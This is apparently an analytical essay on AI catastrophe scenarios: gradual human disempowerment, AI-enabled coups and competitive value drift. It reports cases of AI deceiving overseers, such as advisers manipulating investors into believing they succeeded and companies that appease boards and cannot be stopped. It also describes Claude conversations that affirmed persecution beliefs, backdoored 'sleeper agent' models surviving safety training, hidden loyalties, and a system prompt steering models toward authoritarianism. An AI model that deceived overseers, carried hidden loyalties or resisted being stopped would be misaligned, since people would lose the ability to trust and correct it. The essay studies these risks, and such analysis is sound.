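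Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one retelling, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate, whereas in the original, companies stopped using banks. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who leads and even if one of them briefly wanders off. If competition works like that, making one company's AI safer won't prevent the outcome, because another company will take the same step.

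These processes are gradual in the sense that people lose control through a series of ordinary business decisions, but they need not be slow. In another of Critch's versions, automated companies are covering the Earth with factories by the second year. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch put the additional chance of extinction by this sort of route at 50%, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. This was his personal belief, and few people have published figures nearly as specific.

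The three accounts depend on misaligned AI to different degrees. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't need it, Christiano's assumes that intent alignment has failed, and Critch's depends on it in part. At first, Critch's managers get software that raises production, as they wanted. But training has given the companies objectives that nobody understands, their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them, and eventually nobody can stop them. Software that did what the board wanted would stop when told to, so if alignment succeeds, the first half of Critch's story could still happen, but the second half would need boards that refuse to stop because their rivals won't.

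### Decline that ends in collapse

In those stories the economy works well, but less and less for people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis society itself works worse and worse until it breaks. She relies on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A small fault in one part can grow as it spreads to others and push the whole system past the point of recovery. Electricity grids sometimes fail this way, when the loss of one power station overloads the rest.

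Her scenario, set in 2040, is called the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its dangers: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake recordings and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, including fridges and mirrors, and networks of hacked devices attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because someone might be watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the expected new jobs have appeared, partly because AI systems now maintain themselves.

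Society might survive any one of these, but perhaps not all of them together. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. She also wants to connect the present social harms of AI with the risk of extinction, subjects that researchers tend to treat separately. Much of her scenario involves criminals and terrorists, so it is partly about misuse, and it doesn't require a misaligned superintelligence.

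*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* combines Kasirzadeh's idea with gradual disempowerment. It defines gradual loss of control as she would, but its flowchart follows Kulveit and colleagues. In the flowchart, AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford to live.

It is better to treat collapse and the gradual loss of influence separately, because they call for different precautions. Backup systems and fewer connections through which failures can spread would make a collapse less likely. They would not help people who had lost their influence, and might make things worse for them, because regimes that failed to meet basic human needs have tended to fall eventually, and a sturdier one would last longer.

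### Would people notice and stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to stop a gradual loss of influence, even if they have decades to notice it and object. Any limit on AI gives up some of its benefits, and the larger those benefits are, the more companies gain by evading the limit. A country that keeps people in charge could also end up poorer and weaker than its neighbours, leaving the strongest economies in the countries where people have the least power. In one of Critch's stories, people ask their governments to shut the automated companies down, but the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for survival.

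This reply is much stronger for the late stages than for the early ones. In the early stages, people still have jobs, votes that matter and an army made up of other people. But they would have to act before much had gone wrong, while AI was making most of them richer.

Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. They suggest restricting what AI may own and decide, taxing the revenue it generates, and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect the restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, and to work badly unless many countries adopt them.

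Competitive pressure may also be weaker than these stories assume. One reviewer admired Critch's post but complained that the companies in it always make the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can object to what they do. The reviewer thought more detailed scenarios could resolve most of this problem. Even so, a slower process would help, because people would have longer to act while they still had influence.

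### Would owners stay in charge?

People will presumably still own the AI companies. If every AI system does what its owner asks, shareholders could tell these systems to serve humanity, or at least the shareholders themselves.

Christiano imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. This answers the objection only if the advisers are misaligned, and it leaves open whether honest advisers would protect the investors. Kulveit and colleagues offer a reply that doesn't require dishonesty. AI might work so fast, and on so large a scale, that owners couldn't follow what it was doing on their behalf. An owner who slowed it down to understand it would lose business to one who didn't.

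They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good warning to anyone who expects to stay powerful by holding today's assets. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example doesn't show humanity as a whole losing control to machines.

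Even if the objection were correct, it would reassure only some people. Someone who owns no shares gains nothing from shareholders staying in charge. If owners do keep control of obedient AI, the likely danger is a different one, that a few people hold all the power.

### Would people fight back, and could they recover?

Jedlička's complaint about missing conflict applies to Kasirzadeh as well as to Kulveit and colleagues, because the feedback in their scenarios always makes matters worse. Past resistance to new machines suggests that it need not. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Writers have already gone on strike for protection against AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička imagines that politics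 could split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who want to be rid of it.

He also doubts that the loss would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so AI may spread differently in each place. He uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break caused by people's expectations of advanced AI.

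Not all the historical examples support his argument. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and they protested when employers still needed workers. People nobody needed would have less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues would also say that any region that holds back loses out to its competitors. And if a ruling party kept control of AI, some people would still be in charge, but ordinary citizens might have no more influence than before.

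Kulveit and colleagues show how losses could reinforce each other, but Jedlička is right that they don't estimate how strong that effect would be compared with strikes, elections and revolts. Without such an estimate, their account establishes that gradual disempowerment could happen but is much weaker evidence of how likely it is.

The claim that the loss of influence would be permanent needs its own argument, because people who fail to resist for one century might succeed in the next. Kulveit and colleagues argue that every oppressive system so far has depended on people, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to keep them alive collapsed. A system run by AI would not depend on people in this way.

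That removes one way for people to regain influence, though perhaps not every way. An AI-run society might still fight wars or break down, but this alone wouldn't return any influence to people. They would need something to bargain with, or AI systems that would act for them. Such systems would exist in the case Kulveit and colleagues emphasise, where each AI does what someone asks. Their claim that the loss would be permanent is therefore less secure if AI is obedient than if it is misaligned.

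### Are people already handing over their judgement?

Researchers can check whether people let AI think for them, though they can't yet observe the full process. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

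They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could tell them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into thinking jobs must come before wildlife, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view. Relying on a machine does not by itself make someone disempowered. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but can still go where they want.

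A transcript rarely shows what a user went on to believe or do, so the researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate each conversation for its *potential* to disempower the user. The most common severe problem, distortion of the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which makes harm more likely but doesn't count as disempowerment. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

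In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Claude supplied the emojis and advised them how many hours to wait. Claude also affirmed some users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In a few cases the researchers found evidence of actual harm, including users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted because the messages did not feel like their own.

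Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had given feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They don't attribute the rise to the new models, because different users may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. They also studied only one company's consumer product and looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person who becomes more dependent over a year.

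Even perfect data of this kind would be only indirect evidence about gradual disempowerment, because a person could see the world accurately, act on their own values and still have no influence if nobody needs their work or vote. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a connection. They expect teams of people and AI to outcompete people working alone before AI replaces people outright. If those teams' work reflects values that their human members don't hold, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want.

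Their most relevant finding for this argument may be that users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to conversations in general. The researchers also tested a model of the kind developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. It sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher, even though its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Companies that compete for satisfied users could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. Sharma and colleagues allow for another interpretation, that many people simply like to defer.

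Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measurements, which would track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. A large rise in AI's share of the economy would be the most informative result. If people could still change policy and get what they wanted after that, it would be good evidence that their influence depended less on their usefulness than proponents of the argument suppose.

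## The view that a few people could take lasting power

If people keep their influence only while others need them, someone could also take it from them deliberately. Gradual disempowerment might leave no person in charge, whereas an AI-enabled coup would put a president, a general or the head of an AI company in charge, with the help of AI systems that do what they ask. Someone who rejects every argument about accidents could still worry about such a coup.

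### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist official, and a group of army officers seized Berlin with a few thousand soldiers. The rest of the army would not fight them. But ministry officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down transport and power. He gave up after four days.

Kapp had enough soldiers to take the capital but not enough helpers to run it. Many plotters can't count on the soldiers either. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid shooting one another, so plotters succeed by convincing them that the coup has already worked. Until they are convinced, any of them may refuse, and each new recruit may give the plot away.

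AI could do the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse to help someone seize power. Soldiers may be unwilling to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and tax officials may join a general strike, but armed drones and tax software wouldn't have those reasons to refuse. Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and such systems might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But a few people would then decide in advance what every copy would refuse, whereas the officials in Berlin each decided for themselves.

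### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three conditions that would help a small group to seize power.

One way a few people could take power is through AI systems that are loyal to the head of an institution. Suppose a defence ministry replaces many of its staff with AI that follows the chain of command, and the minister orders the arrest of opposition politicians. A human officer might ask which law allows it, but an AI trained only to obey its superiors would make the arrangements. The minister would not have to tamper with the system, because the ministry bought it to be obedient.

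An AI can also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its official owner while working for someone else, such as the executive who oversaw its training or a foreign intelligence service. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, researchers planted hidden behaviour in a model, and it survived safety training. Because they planted it deliberately, the result is only modest evidence about accidents, but it is better evidence about hidden loyalty, which a plotter would also plant deliberately. A loyalty useful in a coup would have to be more sophisticated than the behaviour in the experiment, because it would need to guide the AI through unforeseen events.

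The last condition is exclusive access to the strongest systems. AI companies use new models internally before they sell them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI matched expert AI researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A few executives who controlled that workforce and kept its abilities secret could use it for planning, hacking or weapons design. Chan and colleagues also mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers.

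A commenter on the LessWrong post about the coups report points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could hardly ask other people to monitor it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. If so, preventing coups would also prevent some accidents, and the chances *a* and *q* in the earlier arithmetic would not be independent.

### Illegal seizure

In Wiblin's 2025 interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from seizures of power by private groups that build their own armed forces. Both are illegal, and both depend on machines that can supply enough force to take over a country and do enough administrative work to keep it running. The machines must obey the plotters, and the remaining human forces must be unable or unwilling to respond in time.

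The plotters wouldn't need to replace an entire army. Kapp took Berlin with a few thousand soldiers while other units stood aside, and AI could have helped him most afterward, when he had no one to run the ministries. This route would still require a lot of hardware. Armies in 2026 still consist overwhelmingly of people, and a company that wanted its own army would have to manufacture it without the state noticing.

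One warning sign would be military AI that accepts orders from a single person, with no second official to approve them and no record that outsiders can inspect. Another would be a company that builds weapons outside government control, or restricts its best model to a small internal group without explaining why. Hidden loyalties in an AI system would produce few such signs, so finding them would take deliberate testing.

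### Legal accumulation of office and exceptions

A leader can also concentrate power through lawful or arguably lawful steps. Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998. A new constitution followed in 1999, his allies enlarged the supreme court in 2004, and a referendum abolished presidential term limits in 2009. Davidson calls this route autocratisation, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on them.

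Chávez needed more than a decade and the cooperation of judges, officials and officers. AI would reduce the number of people a later leader had to win over. Suppose a president declares an emergency after a cyberattack and lets AI systems take over tax inspections, prosecutions and the upkeep of the electoral roll. Each change saves money and is legally defensible. But an official ordered to investigate only opposition donors might have resigned or told a journalist, which the software will not do. Grey and Segerie likewise warn that automated administration removes human discretion from government.

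For this route to work, the law must let the executive automate these jobs without imposing the duties that human officials had. Courts and the legislature must also defer to the executive or fail to keep up with it. Warning signs would include emergency powers that the government keeps renewing, secret instructions for the AI systems that make official decisions, and inspectors who can't examine those systems. Automation would be especially worrying if it came first to the offices that can investigate the leader.

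No single sign would prove much, because an honest government might also automate its tax office. But this route requires the least AI capability. Software good at paperwork and surveillance may be enough, because the leader already commands the police and the army.

### Dominance by one firm or state

Even without overthrowing anyone, a firm or state could become so rich or well armed that it no longer needs anyone else's agreement. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them is vastly better than the rest at planning and acting.

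The lead would have to grow, and it could do so through the loop behind Bostrom's leap, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call *r*. Each advance makes the next one harder, and progress fades if *r* is below 1 but accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growing AI workforce then more than makes up for the difficulty. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, and calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A rival six months behind a leader moving at that speed would be missing about five years of progress at today's pace.

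These estimates rest on limited data, and shortages of computing power or slow experiments could break the loop. A group with a technical lead would also have to turn it into factories, money or weapons before rivals copied it, stole it or attacked. Chan and colleagues note that fear of such a lead could prompt rivals to strike first.

One measurable sign is how much of its own research a company has automated. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. A widening gap between the models a company uses and the ones it sells would be more alarming, as would a decision to stop selling its best models.

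Even a very large lead would not establish lasting political control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone is not permanent disempowerment, and that a full account must explain why the means of correcting it fail. For example, a dominant company still has offices and data centres in a country whose government can send police to them. To rule, it would need that government's cooperation or enough force to resist it. A dominant state has no police force above it, so this route is more plausible for states than for firms. How long such a regime could last is a separate question.

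### The safeguards on offer

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to adopt and enforce rules against helping with coups. Some developers have already published related rules. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation.

Martorell and colleagues also tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, by asking for help in taking power from someone else. On average, the models refused 23.6% of these requests. They refused 13.8% when an individual would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would, so they gave at least some help with more than half of the society-level requests.

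That finding is less worrying than it sounds, because the requests named no illegal methods and wanting a licence that a competitor holds is not tyranny. Two other findings are more worrying. Average refusal rates across all types of request ranged from 1.3% to 35.2% depending on the model, so someone plotting to take power could look for a model that refuses less often. And for requests to take power, the researchers detected no effect of how powerful the user already was, although a rule against coups most needs to stop people who already head an institution.

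People who control how a model is set up may be able to override its rules. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) found in *AuAu* that a simple system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) pushed 15 of 17 models towards promoting authoritarianism. A government that runs its own copy of a model could go further and retrain it. Published rules therefore protect better against ordinary customers than against the people most likely to attempt a coup.

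Independent auditors could help by checking that the model a ministry or company uses follows the published rules and by searching it for hidden loyalties. They would need to see the training process as well as the finished model, because tests might miss a well-hidden loyalty.

Sharing access to advanced AI would weaken the advantage that secrecy gives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between countries. But more people could then misuse it. A narrower version would give courts, legislatures and auditors systems as good as the executive's.

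Legal limits on how officials use AI most directly address the danger that a few people could gain lasting power by legal means. A law could require government AI to refuse any order that would be illegal for a human official to carry out, and to keep records that a court can read. Armed forces could also buy AI from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's AI couldn't affect all their systems.

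### What was in force by late 2026

The most prominent American measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four measures: internal controls on models, a team to ensure they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports and see that the company fixes problems.

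The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit notes that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The companies later set themselves deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a White House statement of 3 December, in which the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, but don't create a penalty for breaking them.

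Consumer law might supply one. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. Advertising audits that a company never carried out could conceivably count as such a practice. The commission's chairman has also warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would protect them from competition. This matters here because safeguards that only the largest firms can afford would themselves concentrate power.

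Even perfect compliance with the accord would do little to prevent a coup. Its stated purpose, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, is to give people confidence that "the technology is operating as intended". An AI that loyally helped the person in charge carry out a coup would be operating as that person intended. The auditors might catch a hidden loyalty if they looked for one, and an independent board committee might restrain a chief executive, but the four measures don't limit what a president may do with AI.

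Trump also created a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Its head said the task force was considering requiring AI developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). At its first meeting, it commissioned work on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Concentration of power was not a separate topic, though it could fall under accountability.

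Constitutions and criminal codes already forbid coups, whatever tools the plotters use. But Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting schemes either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems most likely to be used in a coup.

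### Do rivals keep one another in check?

The simplest objection is that no one is far enough ahead to dominate anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely, and none has kept a clear lead for long. The precedent of nuclear weapons is also reassuring, since the United States was the only country that had them from 1945 to 1949 and it didn't use them to take over the world.

This is a good argument against dominance by one company, at least for now. But outsiders can compare only released models, and an exclusive lead would consist of models a company keeps to itself. Also, the nuclear monopoly ended after four years because the Soviet Union caught up, and catching up would be much harder if the leader's research kept accelerating.

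Rivalry offers much less protection against a seizure of power inside one country. Foreign governments seldom reverse a coup in a powerful state, and competing AI companies there are all subject to the same government. If the president buys from only one company, the other companies' equally good models help the courts only if the courts can use them.

### Do open-weight models spread the power?

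An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If such models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, a small group will struggle to keep powerful AI to itself. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have released capable open-weight models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the parameters of their strongest models.

The Chinese releases are evidence against the idea that a few companies already have a monopoly on advanced AI. An opposition party or a newspaper can run a capable model without permission from a government or an American company. If that model is weaker than the best closed ones, the gap may be trivial when drafting a lawsuit but decisive when breaking into a military network.

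Downloading a model also doesn't provide the computers to run it on a large scale. Someone running one copy can do far less than a company with enough hardware for millions, and Grey and Segerie say so few companies lead because of the computing needed for the most advanced AI. A download doesn't provide soldiers, drones or the legal powers of a president either. Open-weight models are therefore most useful for preventing exclusive access, and least useful against a leader who misuses an office he already holds. This protection also depends on companies continuing to release their models, and any of them could stop.

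But plotters can download the same models and train away any rules against helping them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is right that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it is automatically safe.

### Haven't people predicted this before?

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) describes a state that watches its citizens through their televisions. Governments have since acquired far better surveillance than Orwell described, but voters still remove many of them from office. East Germany came closer than most states to what Orwell described. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff by 1989, roughly one for every 180 people, but the regime collapsed that year.

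This record should make people suspicious of any argument that a new invention will end freedom. Being able to watch everyone doesn't stop a government from being unpopular, badly run or short of money.

But the Stasi's size shows how much human help surveillance used to need. People had to open the letters, listen to the telephone calls and write the reports. When tens of thousands marched in Leipzig in October 1989, the authorities had armed men nearby but did not order them to shoot, partly because nobody could be sure what would follow if they did. Earlier inventions let officials and soldiers do more, but rulers still depended on those people. On this view, AI could end that dependence, so the failed predictions are weaker evidence against the view than they first appear.

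Failed predictions that earlier inventions would lead to tyranny are some evidence against the view that a few people could use AI to take lasting power, because the people who made those predictions also thought their invention was the exception. The view would look much stronger if a government had already used AI to carry out an order that its own officials or soldiers had refused.

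## Competition, drifting values and the reply that such drift is ordinary

Even if nobody stages a coup and everyone has an AI that does what they ask, the values that guide society could still change over the centuries, because some values help the people who hold them to gain wealth and power, while others hold them back. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls this *value erosion*. He generalises from the familiar fear that companies racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety, arguing that intense competition gives people a reason to sacrifice anything they care about that makes it harder to win. He suggests that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. Value erosion is only the part of value drift that competition causes, since values can also drift because of fashion, migration or new religions.

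Suppose two companies sell household robots. One refuses to record what its customers say at home. Its rival records everything, sells the recordings and charges half the price. The rival's managers may value privacy as much as anyone, but if most customers buy the cheaper robot, the first company has to start recording or close. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described the general pattern, in which a group with an advantage eventually puts pressure on all the others, and they either adopt its ways or lose their resources to it.

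Nick Bostrom had already taken this reasoning to its limit in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), an essay that Dafoe cites. People's enjoyment of love, games, art and conversation could evolve because such tastes once helped their ancestors, or at least did them little harm. Bostrom imagines a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. Minds that do nothing but work might then outnumber those that stop to enjoy anything. People might also hand one mental task after another to specialised programs until nobody in the economy was conscious, even though it was busier than ever.

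Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* treats machines doing every job better than people as a separate problem from good values losing the competition. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children supply the values while the guard supplies the labour, and AI could likewise do all the work while people's values directed it. Carlsmith is confident that human labour won't be competitive in the long run. He is more interested in whether good values would lose even if the AI systems serving them were as capable as any others.

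### How a small difference grows

Take two groups that start out equally rich. The Gardeners spend part of their income on things they value for their own sake, such as gardens and music, and their wealth grows by 10% a year. The Builders reinvest that money, and their wealth grows by 12%. After *t* years, the Builders' wealth divided by the Gardeners' is

(1.12 ÷ 1.10)ᵗ.

After 100 years the Builders are about 6 times as rich as the Gardeners, and after 500 years about 8,200 times. By then the Gardeners own roughly 0.01% of everything. No Gardener has changed their mind or become poorer, and after the first century the Gardeners are almost 14,000 times richer than when they started. But if the Builders' wealth determines what gets built, the world will contain very few gardens for its size.

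The result depends heavily on how much the gardens slow the Gardeners' growth. If they slowed it by only a tenth of a percentage point, from 10.1% to 10%, the Builders would be about 1.6 times as rich as the Gardeners after 500 years, and the Gardeners would still own almost 40% of everything. The example also assumes that each group passes on its values perfectly, but Builders might have children who love gardening. Music might also make the Gardeners better at their jobs.

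Growth at these rates also couldn't last. Even the Gardeners would be about 500 billion billion times richer after 500 years, which isn't possible on one planet and is hard to imagine anywhere else. Once growth slows, reinvesting everything no longer gives the Builders much of an advantage.

### Growing first and spending later

The Gardeners could therefore reinvest everything for 500 years, as the Builders do, and plant their gardens only when growth slows. They would end up with as much as the Builders.

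Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, has made this argument about the settlement of space. He imagines one civilisation that wants to fill the stars with happy lives and another that cares only about spreading as fast as possible. Both send out self-copying probes, but the first must also instruct its probes to start making good lives once there is nowhere left to reach. That instruction would take up very little of a probe's memory, which might itself be very little of the probe's mass. If it slowed the probe by a trillionth, the probe would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over a journey of ten billion light-years, which would matter less than variation in the distance between stars.

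The expansion of the universe also helps, because it carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The race therefore has an end, so a tiny disadvantage need not be ruinous, as it would be if the race went on forever. Shulman also notes that computers can check copies against each other and correct errors, so a probe's instructions would mutate far less than an animal's genes.

This is a strong reply to the simple version of the worry, but it assumes that the patient group will still want gardens after centuries of living like Builders, that it will recognise when the race is over, and that it can defend what it owns without spending everything on weapons. It also works only for things that people can postpone. A civilisation can put off making music for 500 years, but parents can't put off caring for their children until growth slows, and promising to be honest later doesn't help someone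 you are deceiving now.

Paul Christiano calls the general idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. On this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for their rivals and use what they gain for better ends. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. Good agents may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering, and they may have fragile human bodies to protect. They may also spend time thinking about what is right and resources on keeping their values stable, while less careful rivals use that time and those resources to compete.

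Carlsmith's most worrying case is a "locust", an agent that wants growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust will burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which someone who wants to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, won't do. Two ordinary rivals in a wasteful race have a reason to make a deal because both would rather slow down, but a locust has no such reason because it likes the race. Carlsmith therefore separates locusts from arms races, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology for making binding agreements could end arms races.

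The obvious remedy for locusts is to stop anyone creating them, or to keep them from growing. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. An authority able to enforce such a ban everywhere would have the lasting power that people fear from a coup, and it could end experiment and learning along with the competition. The remedy in Bostrom's 2004 essay, a single authority at the top of the world order, has the same problems. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of this restraint, at least against locusts.

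Carlsmith also doubts that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and any mind that models itself and its surroundings might be conscious. They might cooperate when it benefited them, and compete in many different ways. He suggests that people might feel about such a world as they do about nature, which has obvious good and bad points. But nobody understands consciousness well enough to count on the locusts being conscious, and animals that cooperate when doing so benefits them are often cruel to the weak.

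### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks people have singled out AI for changes in values that have always happened. A devout English farmer in 1500 would probably have found religious toleration, easy divorce and votes for women appalling, but few people today wish he could have prevented them. If each generation may depart from its ancestors' values, there seems little reason to deny that freedom to the generations after ours.

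Hanson adds that AI systems would be our descendants. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of a creature and its descendants. He argues that people have inherited most of these genes through culture for at least ten thousand years, and that AI now inherits them too. Developers give AI systems human tendencies to express and value friendship, humour, law and liberty, and the AIs that help build later AIs will tend to pass these on.

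Hanson illustrates this with people who want to stop anyone leaving Earth, because settlers in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might attack them. Taking sides might make sense once both groups existed, but before anyone has left, the settlers are just some of Earth's future children. Hanson thinks evolution has made people wary of rivals living alongside them and indulgent towards their descendants, and that they are now treating descendants as rivals. In his view, *aligned* AI means AI that people have enslaved or mind-controlled for ever.

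In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objects that the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proves too much. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, but Hanson replies that natural selection and culture also change human descendants in unpredictable ways. If that were enough to condemn those descendants, the present generation would have to prevent any large and different population from ever existing.

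Hanson also doubts the details of their case. He thinks that joy is probably common among minds, that a mind's training does reveal something about what it will want, and that people may have a long time to respond to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he wrote that part of the reason people are so afraid is "simply fear of change". Frank Lantz wrote in *Tales from the Drift Wars* that Hanson's attempt to recast fear of AI as fear of the future in general reminded him of Nietzsche.

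Hanson is right that a successor isn't bad just because it differs from us, but calling AIs our descendants doesn't make them good. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says a thing's descendants are whatever it causes to resemble it, which includes a novel, a computer virus and, technically, a pebble that another pebble has knocked forward. He does think some descendants deserve far more support than others. One reader replied that he hadn't explained why anyone should care about descendants in this sense. Hanson appeals to what natural selection favours, but it has also favoured parasites such as tapeworms, so being favoured by selection doesn't make something worth caring about.

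His objection about proving too much can also support the opposite conclusion. If ordinary drift would eventually produce a future that people today had good reason to think worthless, that might be a reason to worry about ordinary drift too. Past changes look like progress partly because the people judging them were shaped by them. The farmer would have judged those changes differently. He was surely wrong about votes for women, but being born later doesn't show that someone is right.

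Hanson does think some drift is harmful. According to The Trajectory, a podcast that interviewed him, he warns that humanity is losing the capacity to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the current world order. That gives him a reason to worry about culture whether or not AI is involved.

### Speed, direction and successors

Whether AI makes the problem worse depends partly on how fast values change. Some people told Hanson that AI would change faster than other descendants. He answered that human culture changes quickly too, and that he isn't sure why calendar time should matter rather than how much the creatures involved experience.

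The arithmetic partly supports him. Five centuries of growth at 10% a year is about 69 doublings of wealth. If AI let an economy double every month, and the Builders kept the same proportional advantage, they would be about 8,200 times as rich as the Gardeners in under six years. The end result would be the same as before, but people would have far less time to object before it arrived. A country that votes every four years would hold one or two elections in that time instead of more than a hundred.

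AI could also change the direction of drift, because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, ideas carried by machines could survive without healthy human followers. Hanson replies that human desires are already very pliable. That is true, but ideas carried by people still depend on someone having children. Even a monastery that forbids its monks to have children has to recruit other people's, whereas a population of AIs would not have to care about children at all.

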